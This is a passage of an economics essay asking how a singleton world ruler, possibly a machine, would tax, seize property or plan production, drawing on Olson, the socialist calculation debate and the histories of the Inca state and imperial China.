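As the example of the 100 mills showed, an impatient ruler may gain more from seizing property than from taxing it. Much the same is true of a ruler that expects to lose power soon. Olson pointed out that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by taking any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. If he has no reason to think about the future, he has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

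Suppose the ruler could seize capital worth 200, which now brings in 25 a year in tax, and that seizing it would end this revenue. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of revenue next year is worth to the ruler today, after allowing for its impatience and for the chance that it will have lost power by then. If it leaves the capital alone, starting with this year's tax, the revenue is worth

25 / (1 − δ)

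This is at least 200 only when δ is 0.875 or more. A ruler that discounts the future at 3% a year and is certain to stay in power has a δ of about 0.97. The revenue is then worth 858 to it, so it does much better by taxing the capital than by seizing it. If the same ruler has a 10% chance each year of losing power, the revenue is worth about 198, and it does slightly better by seizing.

A singleton should therefore be less tempted to seize property than an ordinary dictator, because nobody can overthrow it. But in this example, even a ruler certain of lasting forever would seize the capital if it discounted the future at more than about 14% a year. The calculation also assumes that the capital stops producing revenue once its owners lose it, which might not be true if the ruler had machines that could run everything.

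A permanent government doesn't imply permanent rulers. A world dictator will eventually die, unless it is a machine or something else that doesn't age. Olson argued that succession is a particular problem under absolute rule. Any body strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove or constrain the present one, so an absolute ruler can't allow it to exist. He thought this helped explain why people accepted hereditary monarchy even though a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate. An heir gives the king a reason to care about the distant future, and a known heir makes a struggle for the throne less likely.

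Subjects also have to believe that their ruler is patient. The time inconsistency of a ruler's promises remains a problem even when keeping them would be profitable, because subjects can't observe the ruler's discount factor, and it might change. Olson concluded that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible. He wrote that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property and contracts.

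### Nowhere else to go

The same security that makes a singleton patient also frees it from some of the pressures that keep taxes down, including the threat that owners will move their capital abroad. Olson observed that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, even though the dictatorships are short of capital and the democracies have plenty and offer only modest returns. A ruler that wants to keep this capital has to treat its owners better.

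Suppose a country would produce 100 units without tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces output at home by two units, because people stop producing one and move another to a neighbouring country. Output at home is then 100(1 − 2t), where t is the tax rate. Revenue peaks at a rate of 25%, and the ruler collects 12.5 units. If one ruler governs everyone, people can't move production abroad, so each percentage point of tax reduces output by only one unit. The rate that raises the most revenue rises to 50%, and revenue doubles to 25. Total production, including what people had moved abroad, falls from 75 to 50.

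Competition between governments strengthens this effect. If two neighbours both want the same factory, each has a reason to offer a slightly lower tax rate than the other, which economists call tax competition. Governments that keep undercutting one another may end up unable to pay for schools and roads. A singleton would avoid that problem because it would have no rivals, but it could also raise taxes well beyond what schools and roads cost.

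Fear of removal also restrains rulers, as a different model in CORE Econ's economics textbook (*Leibniz 22.2.2*) shows. Each year the dictator gains the tax minus the cost of public services, but higher taxes shorten his time in power. Suppose services cost 10 a year and he stays in power for 40 years minus one year for every unit of tax. He gains the most in total with a tax of 25, which gives him 15 a year for 15 years. If his time in power didn't depend on the tax, only the damage to output would limit how high he raised it.

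An owner under a singleton might therefore face a lower risk of seizure but a higher tax bill. Whether she would be better off depends on how likely her present government is to seize her property. The mill from the previous section costs £100 and earns £12 a year. With a 25% tax and a 10% yearly risk of seizure, its owner would have £98 on average after a year, counting the mill at cost. With a 50% tax and no risk of seizure, she would have £106. If the risk in the first case were only 1%, she would average £108 and prefer the lower tax. The two cases are equal at a risk of about 2.8%. People who now live under predatory governments could therefore gain from a patient singleton that taxed them heavily, while people in countries with secure property would probably lose.

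### Tenure and property rights in actual autocracies

In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), including Olson, tested whether autocrats who expect to rule for longer treat property better. They couldn't observe how long an autocrat expected to rule, so they used how long he had already ruled as a proxy. Between 1948 and 1982, an autocrat had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in his first year and a 20% chance in his second, but less than 10% in most years after the sixth. An autocrat who has already ruled for a long time can therefore reasonably expect to stay in power for longer than a new one can.

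They compared this with six measures of how secure property and contracts were, using data from 1969 to 1990. Two were indexes that private firms sold to foreign investors, covering risks such as nationalisation, unenforceable contracts and corruption. Another was bankers' ratings of the risk that a government would default. The others were inflation, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks, since people who distrust banks, courts or the government tend to hold cash.

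Autocrats who had ruled longer scored better than other autocrats on all six measures, and the link was statistically significant for three. When Clague and colleagues followed the same countries over time, so that lasting differences between countries couldn't produce the result, the link was significant for five. The differences were fairly small. Between an autocrat's second year and his twenty-fifth, the score rose by about 1.3 points on one investors' index, which runs from 0 to 50, and by about 1.5 points on the other, which runs from 0 to 16. The share of money in banks rose by about three percentage points.

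They also measured how long the same family or party had held power, even if its leader had changed. Within countries, this was more strongly linked than the individual leader's tenure to five of the six measures. That is somewhat encouraging for a singleton run by a committee, whose members could change without the committee expecting to lose power. Where a partly effective legislature limited the autocrat, his tenure mattered much less, and the link remained significant only for money in banks. Olson's theory predicts this, since how long a ruler expects to stay in power should matter most where nothing else restrains him.

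The results are mixed for a world republic. Democracies scored better on average than autocracies on every measure, though only two of the differences were significant. But in countries that switched between the two, three measures were significantly better in the autocratic years and the other three showed no clear difference. Clague and colleagues argue that a new democracy offers little assurance that its courts, or even its elections, will last. Its leaders may also confiscate the property of the rich or of unpopular minorities to win the next election. A new world republic might have these problems even if nobody could overthrow it, because being safe from overthrow doesn't create independent courts.

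The study's link between long rule and secure property could also run the other way, because an autocrat who protects property may have a healthier economy and last longer as a result. Clague and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting each autocrat's tenure from his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted. Predicted tenure had a significant effect on only two of the six measures, and for one of them, money in banks, the effect was in the wrong direction. They were sceptical of this test because neither factor predicted tenure well. In other checks, they found no sign that secure property was causing long rule, but no strong proof that it wasn't.

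The estimates also give little reason to expect that permanent tenure would transform how a ruler behaves. The estimated effect grows with the logarithm of time in power, so each doubling of tenure adds the same amount. Extending the estimates from a ruler's second year to its thousandth, far outside the data, would add only about 3 points on the 50-point index. A ruler that knew it couldn't lose power might behave differently from one that had merely lasted a long time, but no ruler in the data was in that position. The subjects of every ruler in the data could also move their money to other countries.

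### Rulers who want something other than revenue

*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not fit. Clague and colleagues' data can't settle this, because their sample leaves out most communist countries, where rulers were most hostile to private property. They also note that a leader whose popularity rests on an ideology opposed to markets might make property less secure the longer he stayed. A long reign would give a ruler that thinks private ownership is wrong more time to abolish it.

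Olson recognised that autocrats want revenue for many purposes, and he thought most of the social cost of autocracy came from their desire for military power, prestige and larger territories. A singleton would have no rival army to match and perhaps little left to conquer, so it might be satisfied with less than the maximum revenue. But it could instead find a new use for unlimited revenue, such as settling space.

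Rulers also seize property to make themselves safer. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, studied how expropriation affects an autocrat's survival in office. They argue that a new dictator's supporters don't know whether he will share the spoils with them or make a deal with the existing elite. In the article's appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, a loyal dictator can prove himself by taking the elite's property, which a disloyal one would be unwilling to do. He does this when the cost is low enough compared with the reward; when it is too high, he behaves like a disloyal one. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015), a study of Peru, adds that the seized property can also help the dictator reduce the threat from the poor.

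This motive can outweigh the loss of tax revenue. Suppose an old elite owns a fifth of the capital in the earlier example, so that seizing its property brings in 40 at once but cuts yearly revenue from 25 to 20. The ruler discounts the future at 3% and has a 5% chance each year of losing power. Leaving the property alone is then worth about 322 to the ruler and seizing it about 298, so the ruler wouldn't seize it. But if seizing the property lowers the yearly chance of losing power to 3%, seizing it is worth about 383, and the ruler would do so. This assumes that other owners don't become afraid and stop investing.

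A ruler with no chance of losing power has no such reason to seize property. Leaving the elite alone would be worth 858 to it, and seizing only 727. If a singleton didn't depend on anyone's loyalty, Albertus and Menaldo's dictator would be a poor guide to its behaviour. A world dictator who relied on human guards and officials could still have a reason to seize, because they might want proof of his loyalty and an elite that was unable to fight back would be easy to expropriate.

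The danger of seizure is likely to be greatest early on, while the ruler is still defeating its rivals or trying to win acceptance. *Economic Nationalism In Latin America and Africa in The Twentieth Century* finds that many expropriations in Latin America aimed to help the lower and middle classes, whereas those in Africa passed property to members of the domestic elite. It attributes the difference partly to the fact that rulers of new nations had a greater need to legitimise their power. A new singleton could have the same need, and confiscating the property of the people it had just defeated would be an obvious way to reward its supporters.

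Whether a singleton would have reason to seize property depends on how it stays supreme. If no subject could match its weapons, however much they spent, a rich subject is no threat to it and is useful as a taxpayer. But if it is supreme only because it keeps everyone else from becoming strong, it would have a lasting reason to confiscate anything that could support a challenge, such as a rocket factory or a very large bank, even if it left orchards alone.

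## Whether one planner could do without market prices

A ruler that seized every mine and factory would have to decide what to make with them. The same steel can go into ploughs or bridges, and a private owner chooses between them by looking at prices. Since 1920, economists have argued about whether a single owner of everything could choose sensibly without a market to supply those prices. They call this the socialist calculation debate because most of them had a socialist state in mind. But the arguments depend on there being only one owner, so they apply equally to a non-socialist dictator or machine.

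### Mises and the unpriced railway

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a state that owned all production goods, the things used to make other things (such as land, coal and machines). He thought people would still trade. If the state gave everyone the same coupons for food, drink and entertainment, a teetotaller would swap his beer for something he liked better. If people generally gave five cigarettes for a cigar, officials would have to respect that rate when they shared out tobacco. People could also keep using money. Consumer goods would therefore have prices, even though one owner had made them all.

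Production goods would have no prices, because the state would never sell them. Mises asked how the state would then decide whether to build a railway. The line would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use up iron, coal, machinery and many kinds of labour. A private company adds these up in money and compares the total with what the line would save. Without prices, the state has a list of tonnes and hours and no way to add them together. It could still order the railway, but only from vague estimates.

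Hours of labour would not work as a common unit, because counting them leaves out the scarcity of raw materials. In one of Mises's examples, two goods each take ten hours to make, including one hour to obtain each unit of a raw material. The first good uses two units of the material and the second uses one. A planner counting only hours would rate the two goods equally, even if the material were scarce.

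Mises allowed that a household could manage without prices, since one person can oversee all of it, and that an economy in which nothing ever changed could, in theory, do the same. He also granted in passing that planners might value a machine by working out which needs would go unmet without it. But he denied that they could express such values in a common unit, as money prices do. Much of his argument depends on that denial, and later mathematical work casts doubt on it.

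### Prices without owners

Take an economy that makes only pumps and lamps. A pump needs one unit of energy and two of metal, and a lamp needs one of each. The planner has 100 units of energy and 150 of metal, and it counts a pump as worth 3 and a lamp as worth 2. If it makes x pumps and y lamps, it has to maximise

3x + 2y

subject to

x + y ≤ 100 (energy)

2x + y ≤ 150 (metal)

If it makes only pumps, the metal runs out after 75 of them, and the plan is worth 225. If it makes only lamps, the energy runs out after 100, and the plan is worth 200. The best plan is 50 of each, which uses up both inputs and is worth 250.

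With one more unit of energy, the best plan would be 49 pumps and 52 lamps, worth 251. With one more unit of metal instead, it would be 51 pumps and 49 lamps, also worth 251. Each input therefore has a shadow price of 1, although nobody has bought or sold anything.

With these two numbers, a department can judge a new product without seeing the rest of the plan. Say an engineer proposes a kettle that needs one unit of energy and three of metal. At the shadow prices its inputs are worth 4, which is the value of the pumps and lamps the planner would have to give up to make it. If a kettle is worth only 3.5, the department should turn it down. The prices hold only within limits, so the planner has to recalculate them after a large change. Once it had 150 units of energy, for example, it would have too little metal to use any more, and the shadow price of energy would fall to zero.

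This answers Mises's objection as he stated it, because the planner can value iron, coal and labour in a common unit, according to how much each contributes to the plan, without anyone owning them separately.

But the planner in the example is given all the information it needs, including how much subjects value pumps and lamps. If they really valued a lamp at 4, they would be best off with 100 lamps, worth 400 to them, and the planner's 50 of each would be worth only 350. The planner also knows how much metal a pump takes, whereas in a real workshop the foreman may have found a way to use less and told nobody. Finally, the planner trusts its departments' reports, but a metalworks manager who wants an easy year might claim he can produce only 120 units when he could produce 150. The planner would then order 20 pumps and 80 lamps, worth 220 instead of 250. It could not detect the lie from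 its calculation, because both shadow prices would still be 1.

### Lange's imitation market

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way for a socialist state to find prices by trial and error. As Jacek Kochanowicz summarises the scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, consumers buy what they like in an ordinary market, while a central planning board sets the price of every input. The managers of state enterprises must take those prices as given, produce as cheaply as possible, and expand output until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of an input when managers want more of it than there is, and lowers the price when the input piles up unused.

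If the board in the pump and lamp economy began by charging 1 for energy and 0.5 for metal, a pump would cost 2 to make and be worth 3. Managers would ask for more metal than existed, so the board would raise the price of metal. Once both prices reached 1, each product would cost as much to make as it was worth. Managers would have no reason to prefer one quantity to another, so the board would still have to tell them to make 50 of each. If costs rose with output, as they often do in reality, managers would settle on the quantities without an order.

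Lange thought his system would improve on a real market. Nobody would receive income from capital, so incomes would be more equal, and the state could plan long-term investment without following every change of opinion about the future.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied that somebody would have to check the managers' work, including whether they had rejected a cheaper method, and that this would take an enormous bureaucracy. He also asked what would motivate the managers, a problem Mises had raised in 1920. The director of a large company often owns shares in it or hopes to, and may expect to pass some of his influence on to his heirs, so he gains when the company does well. A state manager has no such stake. The board could pay him a bonus for beating his target, but then he would have a reason to report that he could produce only 120 units of metal.

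Denis, an economist who re-examined the debate, argues that calculation requires "several control", meaning that different people decide how to use different resources, and that this is compatible with public ownership. If this is right, a singleton could meet the requirement by putting separate managers in charge of its mines and mills. But the managers would be independent only as long as the singleton chose not to overrule them. If they expected it to step in whenever it disliked a result, they would try to guess what it wanted, and their bids for metal would be a less accurate measure of how useful the metal was.

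### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected to central planning because nobody ever has complete information. He accepted that someone who did could work out the best plan, but argued that even this "single controlling mind" would need numbers like shadow prices, because otherwise it would have to rework the entire plan after every small change.

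A board of experts might collect the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle, whose skills are underused, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek gives the example of a shipper who makes his living by filling such ships. These facts are spread among millions of people, and many are out of date within days. Statistics cannot convey them either, because compilers have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

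Someone who runs a workshop knows that workshop but not the rest of the economy, and can learn what he needs to know about the rest from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarce.

This argument gives a singleton good reason to let people on the spot decide and to let prices respond to what they do, but less reason to let them own what they manage. A singleton could put the shipper in charge of its fleet and ask him to fill the empty holds, but he looks for empty holds now because he keeps the profit, and as an official he might not bother. Ownership is one way to get people to use what they know, though a share of the gains might work nearly as well if the singleton could be relied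 on to pay it.

### One big firm

Every large company contains a small planned economy. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets coordinate people so well, and answered that trading is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, bargain and agree a contract for each job. An employer avoids much of this by hiring people for a general purpose and telling them what to do. A company keeps growing until organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it from outside. Coase therefore thought a competitive system had an optimum amount of planning.

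The American economist Murray Rothbard combined this with Mises's argument in his 1962 treatise, *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. Klein notes in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* that it was among the first works to adopt Coase's framework explicitly. Rothbard imagined a Jones Company that spends 100 ounces of gold on materials, turns them into an intermediate good, spends another 15 ounces on finishing it, and sells the product for 140 ounces. The company as a whole is profitable, but its owners want to know which stage earns the money.

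If other firms sell the same intermediate good for 103 ounces, the company can calculate each stage's return. The first stage turned 100 ounces into 103, a return of 3%. The second turned 118 into 140, a return of about 19% (Rothbard's text gives 29%, apparently an arithmetic error). If money earns 5% elsewhere, the company should consider closing the first stage and buying the good from its competitors. But if nobody else makes the good, the company has no outside price to use. Rothbard thought that any figure it chose would then be arbitrary, and that the resulting losses would stop any company in a free market from absorbing the whole economy.

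On this view, planning fails because there is one owner, whether that owner is a state or a private cartel. *Economic calculation and theory of firm*, a 2016 blog post, quotes a later essay in which Rothbard extended the argument to any single group that controls production across a large region or, in the strictest case, the whole world.

A singleton that owned everything would be this strict case, because it would have no outside prices to consult. Mises pointed out that the state enterprises of his day copied improvements from private firms and could do their accounts because a market surrounded them. Soviet planners could later consult world prices.

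The example of the pumps and lamps suggests that the planner's internal prices would not be arbitrary, contrary to Rothbard's claim. Both shadow prices follow from the data, and different ones could lead the planner to make the wrong decision about the kettle. Rothbard objected that mathematical arguments of this sort apply only to an imaginary economy in which everyone knows the future. But a planner can use forecasts and recalculate when they turn out wrong, much as the Jones Company would have to.

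An outside price is valuable mainly because it provides an independent check on managers' reports. If a rival metalworks with the same equipment produces 150 units, a manager who claims he can make only 120 will have to explain the difference. A singleton could preserve part of this check by running several metalworks and comparing them, provided their managers did not collude to under-report.

*Socialism and the Anarchy of Production*, an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, adds that dividing ownership also divides the thinking, and argues that large-scale production requires this. The drawback is that separately made plans may clash. A single planner could avoid those clashes only if it could keep track of everything at once.

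A singleton would also escape the competition that limits planning in Coase's account. A company that does too much in-house loses customers to rivals that buy more from outside. If a singleton planned too much, its subjects and perhaps its ruler would become poorer, but no rival would replace it, so it could go on planning badly for as long as it was willing to accept the losses.

### Whether the sums are too hard

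Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, repeats a joke by his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Fedorenko said that, with the help of computers, a complete and fully checked plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years.

How long planning takes depends heavily on the method. Suppose an economy has ten million products, and the planner wants to know how much of each to make to deliver a given list of final goods. The planner has one equation for each product and must solve them all together, because making steel takes machines and making machines takes steel. The usual method taught in schools, which eliminates one unknown at a time, would need about 330 billion billion multiplications. At a billion a second, that would take more than 10,000 years.

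But if each product uses only about 100 others directly, the planner can work much faster by starting with the final goods, adding the inputs they need, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Each pass takes a billion multiplications. If each pass adds half as much input as the one before, thirty passes leave an error of about a billionth, and the same computer finishes in half a minute.

That produces a consistent plan, but finding the best one is harder. The planner has to choose between methods of production, build whole factories rather than fractions of them, and prepare for bad harvests. An exact solution may be out of reach for any computer. But the planner only has to do better than markets, and Hayek conceded that the adjustments people make there are probably never perfect either. A computer could also run Lange's trial and error internally, without causing real shortages or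 changing anyone's income while it searched.

A harder problem is that the planner's subjects would have computers too. If their businesses and tastes became more complicated as quickly as the planner became more capable, the planner might never catch up. This would matter less if the planner kept most of the world's computing power for itself.

Rothbard thought that Hayek and his fellow economist Lionel Robbins were wrong to stress the number of equations, because this invited the reply that faster computers would solve them. He seems to have been right. Getting the data is harder, and work on computation often sets that task aside. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, for instance, assumes that planners have effective property rights over all means of production, and does not consider how they decide what to aim for. In the pump and lamp economy, that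 means starting with the 3 and the 2 already filled in.

### What AI could find out

In a history of the debate, Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) argue that the calculation problem is still relevant, even though the collapse of communism made central planning look discredited for over a generation. AI gives the problem a new form, since a planner might now gather and use information far better than any ministry could.

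In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib say that markets both aggregate information, by combining what many people know, and elicit it, by getting people to reveal it. They accept that computers make it easier to aggregate information without a market. But they doubt that AI could replace markets in eliciting it, because much of the important information is tacit, meaning that people cannot readily put it into words. For example, a woman may have no idea what a shorter commute is worth to her, but if she has to choose between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby, her choice reveals at least part of the answer.

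A stronger claim, cited from a 1968 work by Hayek, is that the information may not exist until someone faces prices and makes a choice. If so, even the most capable planner could not extract it from them beforehand.

A planner's defenders could answer that it might not have to ask people what they want. It could see which trains they caught and what food they left on their plates, and infer preferences they could not describe. With enough sensors it could keep a separate record of every machine and every ship, so Hayek's complaint that statistics lump different things together would be much weaker. If its own machines did the work, they would acquire the skills that experienced workers struggle to explain, and the planner might be able to copy those skills from one machine to another.

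The planner could meet the stronger claim by running a market for consumer goods. It could give everyone a budget of tokens, offer flats and meals at various token prices, and see what people chose. They would face real prices and have to give up some things to get others, without any of them owning a factory. This is close to what Mises thought a single owner could allow. For consumers, then, the argument about elicitation supports letting people choose at prices much more than it supports letting them own land and machinery.

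There are good objections to the claim that prediction could replace choice altogether. A system that had learned people's tastes from old sales records might do well at first, but tastes and technology change. Mises expected that memories of the competitive economy would guide socialist planners for a while and then become useless, and the same could happen to old sales records. People would also behave differently if they knew the planner was watching. A worker who expects a higher quota after a productive week will hold back, and someone who wants a bigger flat can pretend to be miserable in her present one, whereas in a market, exaggerating how much you want something means paying more for it.

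New products are harder still, because nobody's past behaviour shows whether they will like something unfamiliar. Where subjects own capital, an inventor whom nine investors turn down can try a tenth, who may judge the idea differently. Under a single owner, she has nowhere else to apply if the planner rejects her. A sensible planner would deliberately fund some ideas that it expected to fail, but it would still be choosing among them with the same judgement that may be wrong.

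Goldstein and Salib also make an argument that holds even if AI could gather all the information it needed. Economists have proved that a competitive market without failures such as monopoly or pollution is Pareto efficient, which means that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. So no planner with the same resources and methods could improve on such a market for everyone at once. That is correct, but it shows only that a perfect planner would do no better than a perfect market. It gives a ruler that can already plan well no reason to restore a market. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that real markets never fully meet these conditions, and treat market failure as the crucial question.

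No AI has run a whole economy, so neither side's claims have been tested. The objection that a planner could not process enough information already looks weak. The objection that it could not learn what people want without letting them choose is much stronger, as is the worry about leaving all experiments to one investor.

### Whose preferences the plan serves

A ruler that wanted its subjects to have what they valued would have good reason to keep a real market in consumer goods. It would also have some reason to let them own businesses, since owners who keep their profits look for unused resources, such as empty ships, and try ideas that the ruler would have rejected. This second reason would be weaker the more the ruler could learn by watching its own workshops. Until it knew how much it could learn that way, it could keep private firms alongside its own and compare the results.

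Olson's revenue-seeking ruler cares what people want only insofar as their wants affect what they produce and what the ruler can tax. The ruler would still benefit from their knowledge, so it would probably let them trade as long as they produced more that way.

A ruler with goals of its own doesn't have to discover what things are worth, because it decides that itself. Suppose it wants as many telescopes as possible and has no interest in its subjects' welfare. The 3 and the 2, which are hard to find out when they stand for the wishes of billions of people, are then its own preferences. It still needs accurate reports about metal and energy, and it may want its departments to compete, but internal prices can handle much of that. If the departments were machines that shared its goal, they would also have no motive to lie. Hayek's argument gives such a ruler no reason to let its subjects trade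 with one another.

A ruler that relies on market prices has a reason to limit its own seizures, because fear of seizure distorts those prices. A mill that earns £12 a year for ever is worth £400 to an owner who wants a 3% return and has no fear of losing it. If she faces a 10% chance of seizure each year, the mill is worth only about £83 to her, although it grinds just as much flour. A ruler that took the lower price as a sign of weak demand for flour would wrongly conclude that the world had too many mills.

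## How past rulers without strong rivals treated markets

No singleton has ever existed, so past rulers are only partial comparisons. The Inca and Chinese emperors, the Bolsheviks and Britain's colonial governors could all override most of their subjects most of the time. But unlike a singleton, they had neighbours within reach and could lose power to a revolt or an invasion. They also needed other people's labour, which a singleton might not.

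### What neighbours correct

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene in its affairs, and some of its people may leave. Inventions made elsewhere may still reach it, and the example of richer societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen to a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* treats the loss of emigration as a danger in itself, because people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet."

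The economist Bryan Caplan puts more weight on the example set by richer neighbors. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), examines why the most extreme dictatorships of the twentieth century ended or softened. Military defeat destroyed Nazi Germany, but Caplan denies that economic failure explains the reforms in the Soviet Union and China. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He argues that the reforms came from new leaders who were unwilling to keep accepting the consequences of the old policies, and he thinks this was mainly because they could see richer and happier countries next door. Senior officials were especially likely to see those countries for themselves.

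A regime can cut itself off from such comparisons, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can no longer borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it survive, since officials would find it easier to block all change than to work out which changes were dangerous.

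He also explains why such rulers take over the economy. Control gives them resources, but it also deprives possible rivals of a base, stops people from making plans that conflict with the ruler's, and makes everyone depend on the state for a living. Olson's stationary bandit would leave owners alone to avoid losing output, but a ruler with these other aims might accept that loss. Even a ruler that nobody could overthrow might object to subjects whose plans conflicted with its own.

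Caplan's evidence is thin, as he recognises. The collapses of the Soviet bloc's governments were so closely connected that he counts them as roughly one observation. It is also hard to separate the effect of economic failure from that of foreign example, because officials saw how badly their own economies were doing when they looked abroad. Nor does his account fit China's important retreat after the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which on his figures killed 30 million people. The government gave peasants back their private plots and reopened rural markets while Mao was still alive and few Chinese officials had much contact with the West. Failure at home can apparently move a government part of the way back towards markets without a new leader or a richer neighbour to copy.

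### The Inca state

The Inca empire governed ten million or more people without coins. From about 1400 until the Spanish invasion of 1532, it spread along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to central Chile. Covey and Dalton's *Economies of the Inca World* describes how the empire relied largely on its subjects' labour. After conquering a highland province, the state typically assigned some of the land and herds to the ruler and some to the state religion, and left the rest to local communities and their lords. Subjects then farmed, herded and mined for the ruler and the temples, and built roads and storehouses. In some regions officials grouped households by tens, hundreds and thousands to allocate the work. The state gave land even to garrison soldiers and silversmiths, who grew their own food, so it did not need to pay them money.

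Each Inca ruling couple used their subjects' labour to build country estates near Cuzco, the capital. One such project reportedly employed 150,000 provincial workers to move a river and level a valley. When the couple died, their mummies went on owning the estates, which supported their descendants. Huascar, one of the last rulers before the conquest, complained that the dead held the best land although they had no need to eat. According to one chronicle, he announced that he would confiscate the estates, even though they had built up over roughly seven generations and their owners were the most privileged people in the empire. A civil war and then the Spanish invasion prevented him.

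Historians disagree about how much the Incas' subjects traded. Polo de Ondegardo, a Spanish official in Cuzco, claimed in 1561 that they had no private property and did not barter. He added that people from the coast had carried goods into the mountains to exchange for gold and silver until the Incas conquered the lowlands and tried to monopolise precious metals and fine craft goods. Fernando de Santillán, a judge whose account focused on the coast, reported that subjects there paid tribute in goods and sometimes bartered for them. The oldest surviving dictionary of Quechua, the Incas' language, dates from 1560 and has words for barter, marketplaces and vendors, but none for money.

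MapAspects' *Ecuadorian highlands*, a page on an archaeology website, summarises Hartmann's 1971 case that markets had a larger role under the Inca. The first Spaniards described gatherings that they took for markets, with plenty of staples and luxuries, and Hartmann concluded that the Inca authorities regulated this trade without suppressing it. MapAspects' *Evidence for barter, markets, and marketplaces in the Andes* adds that several chroniclers reported widespread barter at rates that did not follow supply and demand. If they were right, people could swap what they had for what they needed, but the rates would not have signalled when something became scarce, the way Hayek thought prices do.

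The disagreement is partly about geography. The best evidence for markets comes from Ecuador, near the empire's northern edge. Covey and Dalton agree that specialised merchants continued to work there under Inca rule, but conclude that the state suppressed commerce in the central highlands. The Spanish accounts also call for some caution. Philip II sent out questionnaires about Inca practice to justify his own demands on the population, so a description of subjects who owned nothing and owed their ruler labour would have suited him.

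Covey and Dalton suggest that the Incas did without commerce because of where their empire grew. Highland farmers produced little surplus, so the state organised extra production itself, and labour service supplied most of what it needed. The state seems to have tolerated the northern merchants because they brought seashells and metals that it could not otherwise get. By contrast, markets became more important at the centres of the Roman and Aztec empires as those empires expanded.

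### Imperial China

China is the best historical example of extensive private markets under a dominant ruler. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, count 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800 in which one authority governed the whole area between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea. Under the last two dynasties, the Ming and the Qing (1368 to 1912), private owners held most farmland and sold, rented and mortgaged it under written contracts, and merchants carried grain, cloth and tea over long distances. The state taxed them lightly by European standards. The table gives yearly tax revenue per person in grams of silver, using figures compiled by Ko and colleagues.

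| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 211 | 189 | 228 |
| England | 92 | 109 | 172 |
| France | 44 | 49 | 78 |
| European average | 52 | 58 | 77 |
| China | 10 | 12 | 9 |

Silver may have been worth more in China, so another comparison measures taxes against the cost of bare subsistence. In 1750 the average European paid 27% of that cost in tax and the average Chinese 6%. China had so many taxpayers that its government still collected more silver in total than England and France combined in both 1700 and 1750. By 1780 the two countries together collected more than China.

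These figures count against the idea that a ruler with no competitors will tax more heavily because capital has nowhere to go. Ko and colleagues argue that political unity kept peacetime taxes down because a unified empire avoids wasteful competition between states. Europe's governments may have had to hold taxes down to keep merchants from leaving, but they also had to pay for armies to fight one another. The cost of those armies, which a singleton would avoid like a unified empire did, evidently mattered more.

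It is less clear whether a singleton would pass the saving on to its subjects. A Chinese emperor had to worry about tax revolts and relied on distant officials who could pocket part of what they collected. If those limits explain why taxes were light, a singleton with loyal machines collecting its taxes would have no reason to copy the emperor's low rates. Light taxes also don't guarantee a flourishing economy. The Dutch paid by far the highest taxes in the table and were among the most successful traders in the world.

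The Chinese state left domestic markets alone but sometimes restricted overseas trade. The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, and his successors kept the ban until 1567, though enforcement varied. In the 1660s the Qing went further and forced people along much of the south-east coast to abandon their homes and fields and move inland, to cut off supplies to a rival regime on Taiwan. They reopened the coast to trade after conquering the island in 1683.

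In both periods, the government gave up revenue from trade because it feared pirates, smugglers or rebels. The Qing lifted their ban on trade once their rival was gone, which suggests that a ruler with no enemies would have less reason to impose one. The exception would be a ruler that stayed supreme only by keeping everyone else weak.

### Political division and growth

Historians and economists have long argued that Europe grew rich because no one ruled all of it. Montesquieu thought its division into states of similar strength protected liberty. Jared Diamond, as Ko and colleagues quote him, wrote that in China one despot's decision "could and repeatedly did halt innovation", while Europe had dozens or hundreds of competing centres. Joel Mokyr observed that many influential European thinkers took advantage of the competition between states. On this view, a unified order would do slow damage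 because some businesses and inventions would never appear, and this could happen even if its ruler never seized anyone's property.

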